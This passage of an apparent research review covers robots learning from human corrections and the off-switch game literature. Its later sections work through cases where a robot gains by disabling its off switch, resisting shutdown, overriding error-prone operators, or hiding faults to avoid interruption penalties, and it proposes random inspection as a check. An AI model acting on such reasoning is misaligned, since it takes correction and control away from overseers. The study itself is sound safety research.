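Corrections should make up half of the total training weight, so if they are 10% of the log, each one gets a weight of five. The steps just before a takeover get a weight of zero. In two simulated tasks, the robot did worse when corrections made up much more or much less than half. When memory was limited, deleting the runs with the fewest interruptions worked best. The robot then did at least as well as it did with all the data, using only 15% of it on one task and 30% on the other. The corrections in the remaining runs may be the reason, but runs that need help also tend to cover a wider range of situations.

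A robot that learns by copying corrections may not learn to avoid mistakes, because a correction usually begins after something has gone wrong. Spencer and colleagues prove that such a robot can become nearly as good as possible at imitating recoveries while remaining arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. For example, a car could learn to swerve away from walls perfectly and still keep driving towards them.

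They compared HG-DAgger with their own method, which also learns from the steps before a takeover, on a model car that had to turn a sharp corner:

| Driver | Expert's steps needed to stop colliding | All steps needed | Jerkiness of the final steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Spencer and colleagues' method | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human expert | – | – | 0.0114 |

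HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions sooner, so the worst case in the proof did not occur. But it weaved through the corner because most of its examples were abrupt rescues. The test covered a single corner, and the expert was told to intervene for jerky steering as well as collisions.

### Correcting before the mistake

An operator could record fewer rescues by stepping in earlier. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave the operator of a robot arm a headset that draws the gripper's planned path for the next 1.5 seconds in the real workspace. If the path looks wrong, the operator takes over before the robot follows it. In successful runs, the only ones compared, robots trained on these early corrections made only about a tenth as many recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong.

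The PHIL method also changes what the robot learns from a correction. While the operator is in control, the robot computes every half second what it would have done. PHIL pairs each plan the operator rejected with the movement the arm actually made over the same 1.5 seconds. Training then makes the robot favour the actual movement over the rejected plan.

In tests with few demonstrations and five correction runs per task, these were the average success rates over four tasks:

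| Training method | Corrections without the preview | Corrections with the preview | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| PHIL | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The preview alone hardly helped HG-DAgger, but with a mixture of early and late corrections it did almost as well as PHIL at its best, which suggests that a robot benefits from seeing some rescues. PHIL did very badly with the mixture, which could be a problem in practice because operators will sometimes miss a mistake in the preview and have to correct it late. Each task's success rate comes from only 25 trials, but the drop from 54% to 12% is too large to be chance.

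### Treating silence as approval

Spencer and colleagues assume that an operator who doesn't step in finds the robot's behaviour good enough. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), gives every action in every state a cost Q(s,a), and the car takes the cheapest action. Training pushes the costs towards three conditions:

steps the expert let pass: Q(s,a) ≤ 0

the last steps before a takeover: Q(s,a) > 0

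steps during a takeover: the expert's action costs less than any alternative

A violation counts in proportion to its size, so if the expert let an action pass and the car gives it a cost of 0.3, this adds 0.3 to the training loss. The model car plans 15 steps ahead, about three metres, and has usually been heading for trouble for that long when the expert takes over. The second condition therefore covers the last 15 steps. (This is the fixed window that did poorly in the driving tests by Zhu and colleagues.)

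The first two conditions need only the timing of interruptions. Spencer and colleagues conclude that a robot could learn a near-optimal policy from emergency stops alone. But their proof covers the training loss, which, as printed, is also zero for a car that assigns every action a cost of exactly 0. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the car can tell good driving from bad.

They also varied how strict a simulated expert was, using five thresholds. The car learned best with a threshold in the middle. A strict expert prevented it from making the mistakes it could have learned from, while a lenient expert gave it almost no corrections and no demonstrations.

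When ordinary people don't interrupt, that is weaker evidence that they approve. In *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (2024), Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues had 13 people watch a robot do household chores. Many stepped in only after the robot had failed beyond repair, for example by wiping all the "broken glass" onto the floor. Some participants also didn't mind when the robot bumped into things. EIL would count most of the wiping before the glass fell as good enough. The researchers plan to add a warning button that doesn't stop the robot, so that people can report a likely mistake without having to decide whether to interrupt.

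### Combining corrections with a task reward

If a robot also has a task reward, it can use the reward to judge the corrections. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how HIL-SERL, a leading method for training real robot arms, and similar systems do this. They keep one store of everything that happens during training and another of human actions only, which contains demonstrations and a second copy of each correction. The learning algorithm draws equally from both stores, so it replays corrections disproportionately often, but it values them by the reward that follows.

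Zhao and colleagues argue that this wastes good corrections, because the robot still has to discover their value by slow trial and error. Pure imitation, on the other hand, holds the robot back when the corrections are poor, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that many are no better than the robot's own action. SiLRI, the method Zhao and colleagues propose, decides separately for each state how closely the robot must follow people:

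|π(s) − β(s)| ≤ κ · σ(s)

Here π(s) is the robot's action, β(s) is the average human action in that state, σ(s) is how much human actions vary there, and κ is a constant. When people hung a decorative knot, they picked it up in much the same way every time, but their movements varied more where the task required precision. If κ = 1 and human actions vary by 2 mm at the pick-up and 10 mm at the hook, the robot has to stay within those distances of the average human action. Within those limits, it follows the task reward. A separate network sets how strongly to enforce the limit in each state and increases the enforcement wherever the robot exceeds it.

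SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, saving 18 minutes, and reached 100% on long tasks where other reinforcement learning methods struggled. The method relies on operators being right when they act consistently, so it would also keep the robot close to an operator's consistent bad habit.

With a fixed task reward and no interruption penalty, the operator has less influence over which behaviour is rewarded. In SiLRI, the robot receives 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step, so finishing 100 steps sooner adds about 5 to its total reward, regardless of who is operating it. An impatient operator still affects which situations the robot experiences and how many of the logged actions are the operator's rather than the robot's.

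SiLRI uses small networks because retraining large robot models while the robot is working takes a lot of computation. These large models, called *vision-language-action models*, are pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to Zhao and colleagues, one method, ConRFT, adopts HIL-SERL's correction system and combines imitation with Q-learning. Another, HAPO, uses interventions as evidence of which actions people prefer.

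PHIL needs no task reward and retrains the model after the corrections are complete. Jiang and colleagues tested it on the vision-language-action model X-VLA, whose average success rate over three tasks was 32% before any corrections. Five correction runs per condition raised the average to 58% with HG-DAgger and 77% with PHIL. The largest gain was on putting a lemon in a drawer, where PHIL raised the success rate of the model trained on 30 demonstrations from 0% to 100%. A few corrections can therefore greatly change even a large pretrained model, so the habits of one operator could have a large effect.

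### A model of the decision to step in

Unlike these methods, *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık) models what the operator expects the robot to do next. The paper gives the example of a robot arm moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. A person who thinks the arm will hit the jar is likely to step in, especially if the jar is glass rather than plastic.

Their model first considers what the person would do after taking over. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to e^Q(s,a). For each action a that the person might choose, the probability of stepping in is

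Φ(Q(s,a) − average Q of the actions the person expects from the robot − c)

where c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability: Φ(−1) ≈ 16%, Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(1) ≈ 84%. This is what makes it a *probit* model. The overall probability is the average over all the actions the person might choose.

The formula also covers a newcomer and an experienced operator who want the same thing but disagree about whether a stuck robot will free itself. If taking over has a value of 5 and requires an effort of 1, a newcomer who expects the robot to stay stuck, and so values leaving it alone at 3, takes over with probability Φ(5 − 3 − 1) ≈ 84%. An experienced operator who expects it to free itself, and so values leaving it alone at 4.5, takes over with probability Φ(5 − 4.5 − 1) ≈ 31%.

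The robot doesn't know the Q-values, but it only needs the differences between them, which it can calculate from the person's choice probabilities. Since these probabilities are proportional to e^Q, the difference between two Q-values equals the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities. If a person would brake 80% of the time and accelerate 10% of the time, the Q-value of braking is ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 2.1 higher than that of accelerating. The method therefore trains two networks. One predicts what the person would do and also becomes the robot's new policy. The other predicts what the person expects the robot to do.

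Training minimises

½ × (error in predicting whether the person steps in) + ½ × (error in predicting what the person does)

The first term uses every step, including those where the person did nothing. The model can explain a step without an intervention by rating the robot's expected action almost as highly as the person's own, or by estimating that the person expected a better action than the robot would have taken. Both explanations may fit the data, so Korkmaz and Bıyık initialize the second network using three runs that they also show to the participant, and they assume that people know the robot well. This assumption would probably not have held for the novices in the tunnel study.

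The researchers set c by hand for each task, so the method also does not learn how reluctant each person is to step in. If one operator is more tolerant than another, the model can only account for the difference by changing its estimate of which actions are good or of what the operator expected.

In four simulated tasks with 15 supervised runs each, MILE performed best or tied for best. In a longer test on two of the tasks, after ten rounds it had matched the simulated expert that supervised it, and it later surpassed that expert. However, the simulated experts used MILE's formula to decide when to step in, which gave MILE an advantage over methods with other assumptions.

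The test with a real arm and a real person is better evidence. The arm had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. Its starting policy, copied from 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods barely improved. In the study with ten participants, the model predicted interruptions better than an ordinary neural network did. It also beat always predicting that nobody would step in, which would have been right about 60 to 70% of the time.

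MILE can't represent an operator who waits to see whether the robot recovers, because it uses only the current state. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge this and suggest tracking how the person's expectations change over time.

### Inferring what the person wanted

The point at which someone stops a robot can show what they care about and how much. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues propose to learn a person's idea of a "safe" distance from how close the robot is to an obstacle when that person stops it. In their planned study, people interrupt a robot doing chores, choose the reason from a list and demonstrate the correct behaviour. A network then learns to predict the reason from the time of the interruption and the movements of the robot and nearby objects. When a new user interrupts, the robot would state the predicted reason, such as the angle of a knife. The researchers would have the robot give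 some participants a wrong reason, to check whether people simply like a robot that explains itself.

The researchers have completed only the pilot study, so there is no evidence yet that the method works. It would also have to correct for reaction time. If an arm moves toward an obstacle at 20 cm per second and the person reacts a second late, a stop 10 cm from the obstacle indicates a preferred distance of 30 cm. The model also assumes that people who interrupt in the same state do so for the same reason. It allows for people who prefer different distances, but not for cases like the warehouse example, where the owner might stop the robot in the rain either to protect its motors or to satisfy an insurer.

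Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, turn each correction into comparisons and use them to learn how much a person values each moment of the robot's movement, without asking the person for reasons. They learn from when the person stepped in by assuming that the value fell at every step until the interruption. They learn from how the person corrected the robot by matching the corrected path with the robot's planned path at 30 points and assuming that the corrected path was better at each one.

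The researchers tested both on 876 corrections from 120 people. When they were choosing between versions of the method, comparisons from before the interruption better predicted when a person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds compared with 1.18. Comparisons from the correction itself were better for working out where the person wanted the arm to go, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct answer of 0.07 compared with 0.16. Combining the two kinds of comparison did well on both tasks. Shuffling the order of the values before an interruption made the combination's prediction of its timing less accurate, so the way the value changed over time helped predict it.

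The combination also worked about as well for people whose corrections it had never seen, while a version of MILE that Wang and Fitzgerald adapted to the task got significantly worse at identifying those people's goals. But every trial had a correct target, so participants had little room to want different things. The result suggests that people reveal a shared goal in similar ways, but it is little evidence about preferences that vary, such as patience or a comfortable distance. Wang and Fitzgerald also haven't yet used the learned values to train a robot.

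### Takeovers with no visible cause

A driver may take over from an automated car for no reason that its developers can find. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards such takeovers so that they don't distort the car's training. It defines the reason for a takeover as behaviour by another road user that the driving policy has rarely encountered before. A model trained on the policy's past experience generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user a second ahead. The behaviour counts as unusual if the real position had a probability below 0.01%. The method counts everything from the first unusual moment until the takeover as the reason. If nothing unusual happened, it discards the takeover as "casual".

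If it finds a reason, it builds a simulation around the unusual behaviour and trains the policy there. Zhou and colleagues reconstructed cases from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, trained on fewer than 5% of them, and compared the results:

| Training | Person rushing across the road: passed / collided | Car cutting in: passed / collided |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recording | 55% / 45% | 58% / 42% |
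| Simulation with a randomly chosen start of the reason | 49% / 12% | 50% / 35% |
| DRARL | 82% / 0% | 81% / 6% |

With a random start, the car often became too cautious, and it got stuck in 39% of the crossing cases. When the simulation assumed that the reason for the takeover arose at the moment of takeover, the policy hardly improved, which supports the view that the reason usually arises earlier.

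The evidence that DRARL recognises casual takeovers is much weaker. The researchers took 2,400 moments from normal driving and treated each one as a casual takeover. The method found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of them, or 99.7% when it considered only road users within 20 metres. This shows that it rarely finds unusual behaviour in ordinary traffic, but a driver who takes over in ordinary traffic may still have a reason.

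Schwager and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers recorded why they had overridden their cruise control on real roads. The most common reason was a preference for a different speed when no other traffic was involved. The more often drivers did this, the less satisfied they were with the system. DRARL would probably discard all of these interventions, because no other road user did anything unusual.

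In their own simulator study, Schwager and colleagues had the system learn from every intervention. The share of driving time with an intervention fell from 55% to 23%, and average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone tried the ordinary system first, so practice may explain some of the change. If the system had discarded interventions that nothing in traffic had prompted, it would have had nothing to learn from, and drivers would have had to keep correcting it on every trip.

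But the system also learned from accidental interventions, and the drivers affected found it irritating to undo them. Schwager and colleagues therefore suggest collecting interventions over several drives and learning only from those that a driver repeats in the same place. This would complement DRARL, since a single takeover when a cyclist rushes across the road deserves attention even if it never happens again. If a driver accelerates out of the same bend every morning, that is probably a preference, even with no other car in sight. A takeover that has no visible cause and never recurs gives the car little to learn from, unless someone asks the driver about it.

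But this kind of preference belongs to one driver. A company that used it to retrain all its cars would impose it on everyone else.

### Several operators and one robot

Robots in a factory or fleet usually have more than one supervisor. If the log doesn't record who was on duty, the robot learns from a pooled interruption rule, the average of the operators' rules weighted by the time each one supervises. Learning from this pooled rule doesn't generally lead to average behaviour.

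Suppose one operator stops a robot whenever it comes within 50 cm of a person, and another only when it comes within 20 cm. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for an interruption and 0.3 for the time lost on a detour that keeps it 50 cm away. If the strict operator supervises a quarter of the time, passing at 20 cm brings an average penalty of 0.25, so the robot always passes close, even during the strict operator's shifts. If the strict operator supervises 40% of the time, the average penalty for passing close rises to 0.4, so the robot always makes the detour. Passing at 35 cm would not reduce interruptions, because the strict operator would still stop the robot there. A change in the work schedule could therefore change the robot's behaviour even if neither operator changes standards.

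The effect of pooling operators' corrections depends on the learning method. If one operator steers left round an obstacle and another steers right, a robot that copies the average drives straight into it. Sirius can avoid this because its network can represent several ways of acting in the same situation. With SiLRI, the disagreement increases σ(s), so the robot has more freedom to follow the task reward. That works well if the reward covers what the operators disagree about. But if they disagree about how close the robot should come to people, and the reward ignores that distance, the cautious operator's corrections lose influence.

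EIL would receive contradictory labels if one expert judged some driving good enough and another judged the same driving bad. A cost of exactly 0 satisfies both labels, so the robot can end up with no preference for or against that driving. Spencer and colleagues leave learning from several experts to future work and suggest estimating a separate threshold for each expert.

Whether to treat operators separately depends on why they differ. If a newcomer steps in early because they don't know that the robot can free itself, the robot should learn mainly from people who do know. If two experienced operators want different distances, the robot could keep a setting for each operator, or their employer could choose one. A model like MILE could in principle share one policy between all operators while separately estimating each person's expectations and reluctance to step in. That requires a log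 that identifies the operator, and enough interruptions from each one.

Using a single operator avoids contradictory data, but it also teaches the robot that person's habits. Liu and colleagues trained and tested Sirius with one operator per task, and they warn that the results may reflect that operator's skill, familiarity with the system and tolerance of risk.

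## When a robot has reason to let itself be interrupted

In the Off-Switch test, some learning algorithms disabled the switch and others left it alone, but none had a reason to keep it working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that does have one. It tries to do what a particular person values, but isn't sure what that is. If the person stops it, that is evidence it was about to do something the person wouldn't like.

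### Act, switch off or ask

The game lasts one round. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, where U can be positive or negative. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. It has three options:

- act at once, for example after disabling the off switch, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and wait, which yields U if the person allows it and 0 if the person switches the robot off

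Suppose the person judges correctly and allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger, so the other two options are never better. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better on average, even if the robot is almost sure that the action is good.

Take an action that is worth +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4:

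acting: 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1.0

switching off: 0

waiting for a faultless operator: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8

Waiting is worth 0.8 more than acting because the operator prevents the bad outcome.

The argument requires the person's decision to depend on U. If the person pressed the switch at random half of the time, waiting would yield only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a person to lightning. The rain in the warehouse example is similar, since the robot can't learn from it whether the owner wants the boxes carried. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their work complementary to that of Orseau and Armstrong, who studied whether a robot can learn its task despite being interrupted, not whether it gains by allowing the interruption.

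### Operators who make mistakes

If the operator makes the wrong decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

0.6 × 3 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 2 × q = 1.8 − 2.6q

The expected value of letting the operator interrupt falls below the 1.0 from acting once the operator's error rate, q, exceeds 0.8/2.6, or about 31%. At that error rate, a stop lowers the probability that the action is good from 60% to 40%, so the action's average value is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. At higher error rates, the robot expects the action to be worth taking even after the operator rejects it.

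*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the operator separate error rates for good and bad actions. Waiting for an impatient operator, who stops good actions with probability q but never lets a bad one through, is worth 1.8 × (1 − q), so the robot does better by acting without waiting once q exceeds 44%. Waiting for an inattentive operator, who lets bad actions through with probability q but never stops good ones, is worth 1.8 − 0.8q. This never falls below 1.0, the value of acting without waiting, because an operator who approves everything is no worse than no operator. In this game, only operators who interrupt good work give the robot a reason to bypass them.

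An impatient stop is correct if the operator minds the delay more than they value the finished job, which makes U negative, and a mistake if they would have been glad of the finished job. The game takes U as given, so we can't use it to tell which is true of someone who always steps in after 40 seconds.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their noisy operator allows the action with probability

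1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more randomness. With β = 1, the operator in the example allows the good action 95% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, so waiting yields about 1.62. With β = 5, it yields about 0.84, and the robot should act. Their example of a very poor judge is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car is nearly certain about what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

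### When the robot becomes confident

The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the fewer operator errors it can tolerate. If the action in the example is good with probability 0.9, waiting is worse than acting once the operator errs more than 6.9% of the time. At 0.98, the limit is 1.3%. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives the example of an assistant that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. It considers every value from −10 to 90 equally likely for what the booking is worth to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking a faultless Alice is worth 40.5, so an error rate above about 1.2% makes asking the worse choice.

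A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring to an operator who never makes mistakes, and loses by deferring to one who does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise derives that deferring to an error-prone person is never the best choice for a robot without uncertainty.

Learning tends to make a robot less obedient. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes simulations in which a robot inferred a person's preferences from a series of imperfect orders. As the robot learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It also served the person better than a robot that always obeyed, and in the long run its advantage was largest with the most erratic people.

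If a robot has learned the right preferences, its disobedience may be harmless. Gleave accepts this in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), but gives the example of an AI wrongly convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, the AI may conclude that you are biased against admitting your true preference.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* raises another difficulty: a robot may resist shutdown while it is still uncertain, because it expects to learn more later. If the operator in the worked example errs 10% of the time, waiting yields 1.54. A robot that could disable the switch, find out U some other way and act only if U was positive would get 1.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision.

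Even if the person is the only source of information, the robot may gain more by hearing the person's answer and then deciding than by obeying it. Neth points out that a robot that defers gives up the option of hearing a "no" and acting anyway. If Alice's answer is wrong 2% of the time, deferring to her is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because the assistant would make the booking either way. Neth adds that a robot designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes might choose not to listen, since the answer could mislead it.

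Freedman and Gleave show that a robot can also lose its reason to shut down when the game has more than one round. In their example, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other +1. It proposes the action worth −1, and the person tells it to shut down. With 99 rounds left, the robot does better to stay on and propose the other action. They fix this by letting the person answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without ending the game. If the person still says "shut down", this indicates that no available action is worthwhile.

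Asking may also take up the person's time. In the worked example, the robot should stop asking if the time each question takes is worth more than 0.8. Freedman and Gleave doubt that anyone would want a household robot that requests permission before picking up each mug. They also note that most of the disobedient robots in their examples pause or gather more information and are unlikely to carry out the rejected action. This is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence comes from a few small games, not from tests on real systems.

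### When the robot misunderstands the person

A robot may also be confident because its model of the person is too simple. Suppose a delivery robot assumes that its owner cares only about speed and battery use. One night, the owner orders it to take a route that is slower and uses more power so that it won't wake the neighbours. No weighting of speed against battery use makes that route the best one, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and ignores it.

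Milli and colleagues found that a robot obeys less than it should when its model is missing features, and obeys more when its model includes irrelevant ones. They recommend that designers include too many features rather than too few. They also suggest checking whether the robot would obey a person's first order. With one common way of estimating preferences, it nearly always should, so a refusal probably means that its model is missing something.

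*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's reason to obey. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference only the person knows. In 10% of cases, a wrong sign in its code makes the robot value the risky path at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky path whatever the person says and ignores an order to shut down. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and the risky path is worth −50. This produces an expected loss of 2.5, which is more than the person could gain in any other case.

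If the designers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the person can stop the faulty robot in time and gets 0.9 on average. This rule is close to what the ISO standard requires of an emergency stop, and it depends on one small piece of software rather than a correct model of everything the person values. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal without passing through the states where the stop works, it avoids those states and the person suffers the loss again.

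Carey also considers giving the robot extra reward for shutting down. If the extra reward is large, even a sound robot shuts down and accomplishes nothing. If it only replaces the reward the robot would lose by shutting down, the faulty robot won't avoid shutdown when avoiding it slightly lowers its reward, but will when avoiding it slightly raises its reward.

### When robot and person know different things

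In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and show that the robot's best choice may then be to bypass even a person who judges perfectly.

In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting some files. It knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind, but not which operating system the person has. The person knows the system but not the kind of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

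| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which yields an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code, which yields (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is better because legacy code is worth running on average and never does much damage, while modern code can crash the older system.

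If either the person or the robot knows everything the other knows, that one can make every decision without loss. Otherwise, giving the person more information can mean that the robot should defer less, as Garber and colleagues show in an example with three versions of the operating system. When the person can see only whether the version is 1 or 2, the assistant should always ask. When the person can see the full version number, the assistant should ask about only one of the two kinds of code. The pair's best result still rises from 1 to 4/3, because asking now tells the person which kind of code it is, and a person who knows the full version number can use that information.

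If the robot can tell the person everything it has observed, always deferring is again one of the best strategies, but a robot arm's operator rarely gets that much information. Limited communication doesn't necessarily help, because even one extra message can make the robot defer less.

Garber and colleagues don't conclude that such robots should avoid shutdown. The shared payoff may leave out things the person cares about, so maximising it may not serve the person.

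### Deference without uncertainty

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch game starts with a robot that already tries to serve a person's interests, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The paper proposes a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's alternative, in which the agent has no preference between longer and shorter runs, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal to accept shutdown.

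*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead ranks the agent's aims in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the task. No amount of task reward can outweigh a higher aim. Nayebi proves that this ranking works in a version of the game by Garber and colleagues, and that the chance of violating a safety aim stays bounded over many steps even if the agent has learned each aim imperfectly.

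In the worked example, such a robot would wait even for an operator who errs 40% of the time. It would get 0.76 on average instead of the 1.0 it expects from acting. A designer who doubts the robot's estimates might well accept that loss, because the 1.0 depends on those estimates.

### Avoiding faults and avoiding notice

An interruption penalty gives the robot a different motive. In the off-switch game, a bad action is what does the harm, and being stopped costs the robot nothing. With a penalty, the stop itself is a loss. Suppose the operator in the worked example never stops a good action but may miss a bad one, and the robot loses 3 each time it is stopped:

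| Bad actions the operator stops | Value of waiting, no penalty | Value of waiting, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Half | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without a penalty for interruptions, the robot does best with the most observant operator. With the penalty, it does best with an operator who notices nothing, and it gets more reward by acting at once than by waiting for a faultless judge, because each stop avoids a loss of 2 but brings a penalty of 3. A penalty below 2 would leave the robot better off with the observant operator, but only because its reward also counts the damage from a bad action. If the reward counts only interruptions, as in RLIF, every fault the operator catches only lowers the robot's reward.

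A penalty can therefore fall because the robot makes fewer faults or because the operator sees fewer of them. Suppose a robot makes a fault in 20 of every 100 jobs and the operator catches 18. After more training, the operator interrupts only 9 times per 100 jobs. The robot may now make 10 faults, of which the operator still catches 90%, so one goes unseen. Or it may still make 20 faults, but in ways that the operator catches only 45% of the time, so 11 go unseen and the penalty is the same as if it had made 10.

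The second result can occur even if the robot has no model of the person watching it, because training strengthens any behaviour that is followed by fewer interruptions. In Road Runner, for example, the program found a way of dying that the Blocker failed to detect. A robot that does model the person could reach the same result deliberately.

Uncertainty about the person's values doesn't fully remove this problem. Garber and colleagues describe a person who ignores what the robot's decision to ask reveals about the situation. Giving that person more information can make the outcome worse, so even a robot that shares the person's goal may have a reason to leave them less informed.

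An independent check of finished work can distinguish a robot that makes fewer faults from one whose faults go unseen. In the example, 91 jobs run without interruption. Suppose an inspector examines 30 of these at random. If the robot's faults go unseen, the sample will contain between three and four faulty jobs on average, with about a 1% chance of containing none. If the robot has improved, the sample will usually contain none. The inspector has to sample uninterrupted jobs because those are the ones with unseen faults.

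The check should also cover faults that leave no trace in the finished job, such as passing too close to someone. Detecting these may require separate sensors. The results should not be used in the robot's reward, because the robot would then learn to satisfy the inspector as well, and the evaluators would need another check that it hasn't trained on.

Evaluators can also vary how well the operator can see. If a second observer or a better camera reveals many more faults in the same robot's work, the original count missed them. The Off-Switch test doesn't cover this, because a robot can leave the switch alone and still make faults that don't prompt anyone to press it.
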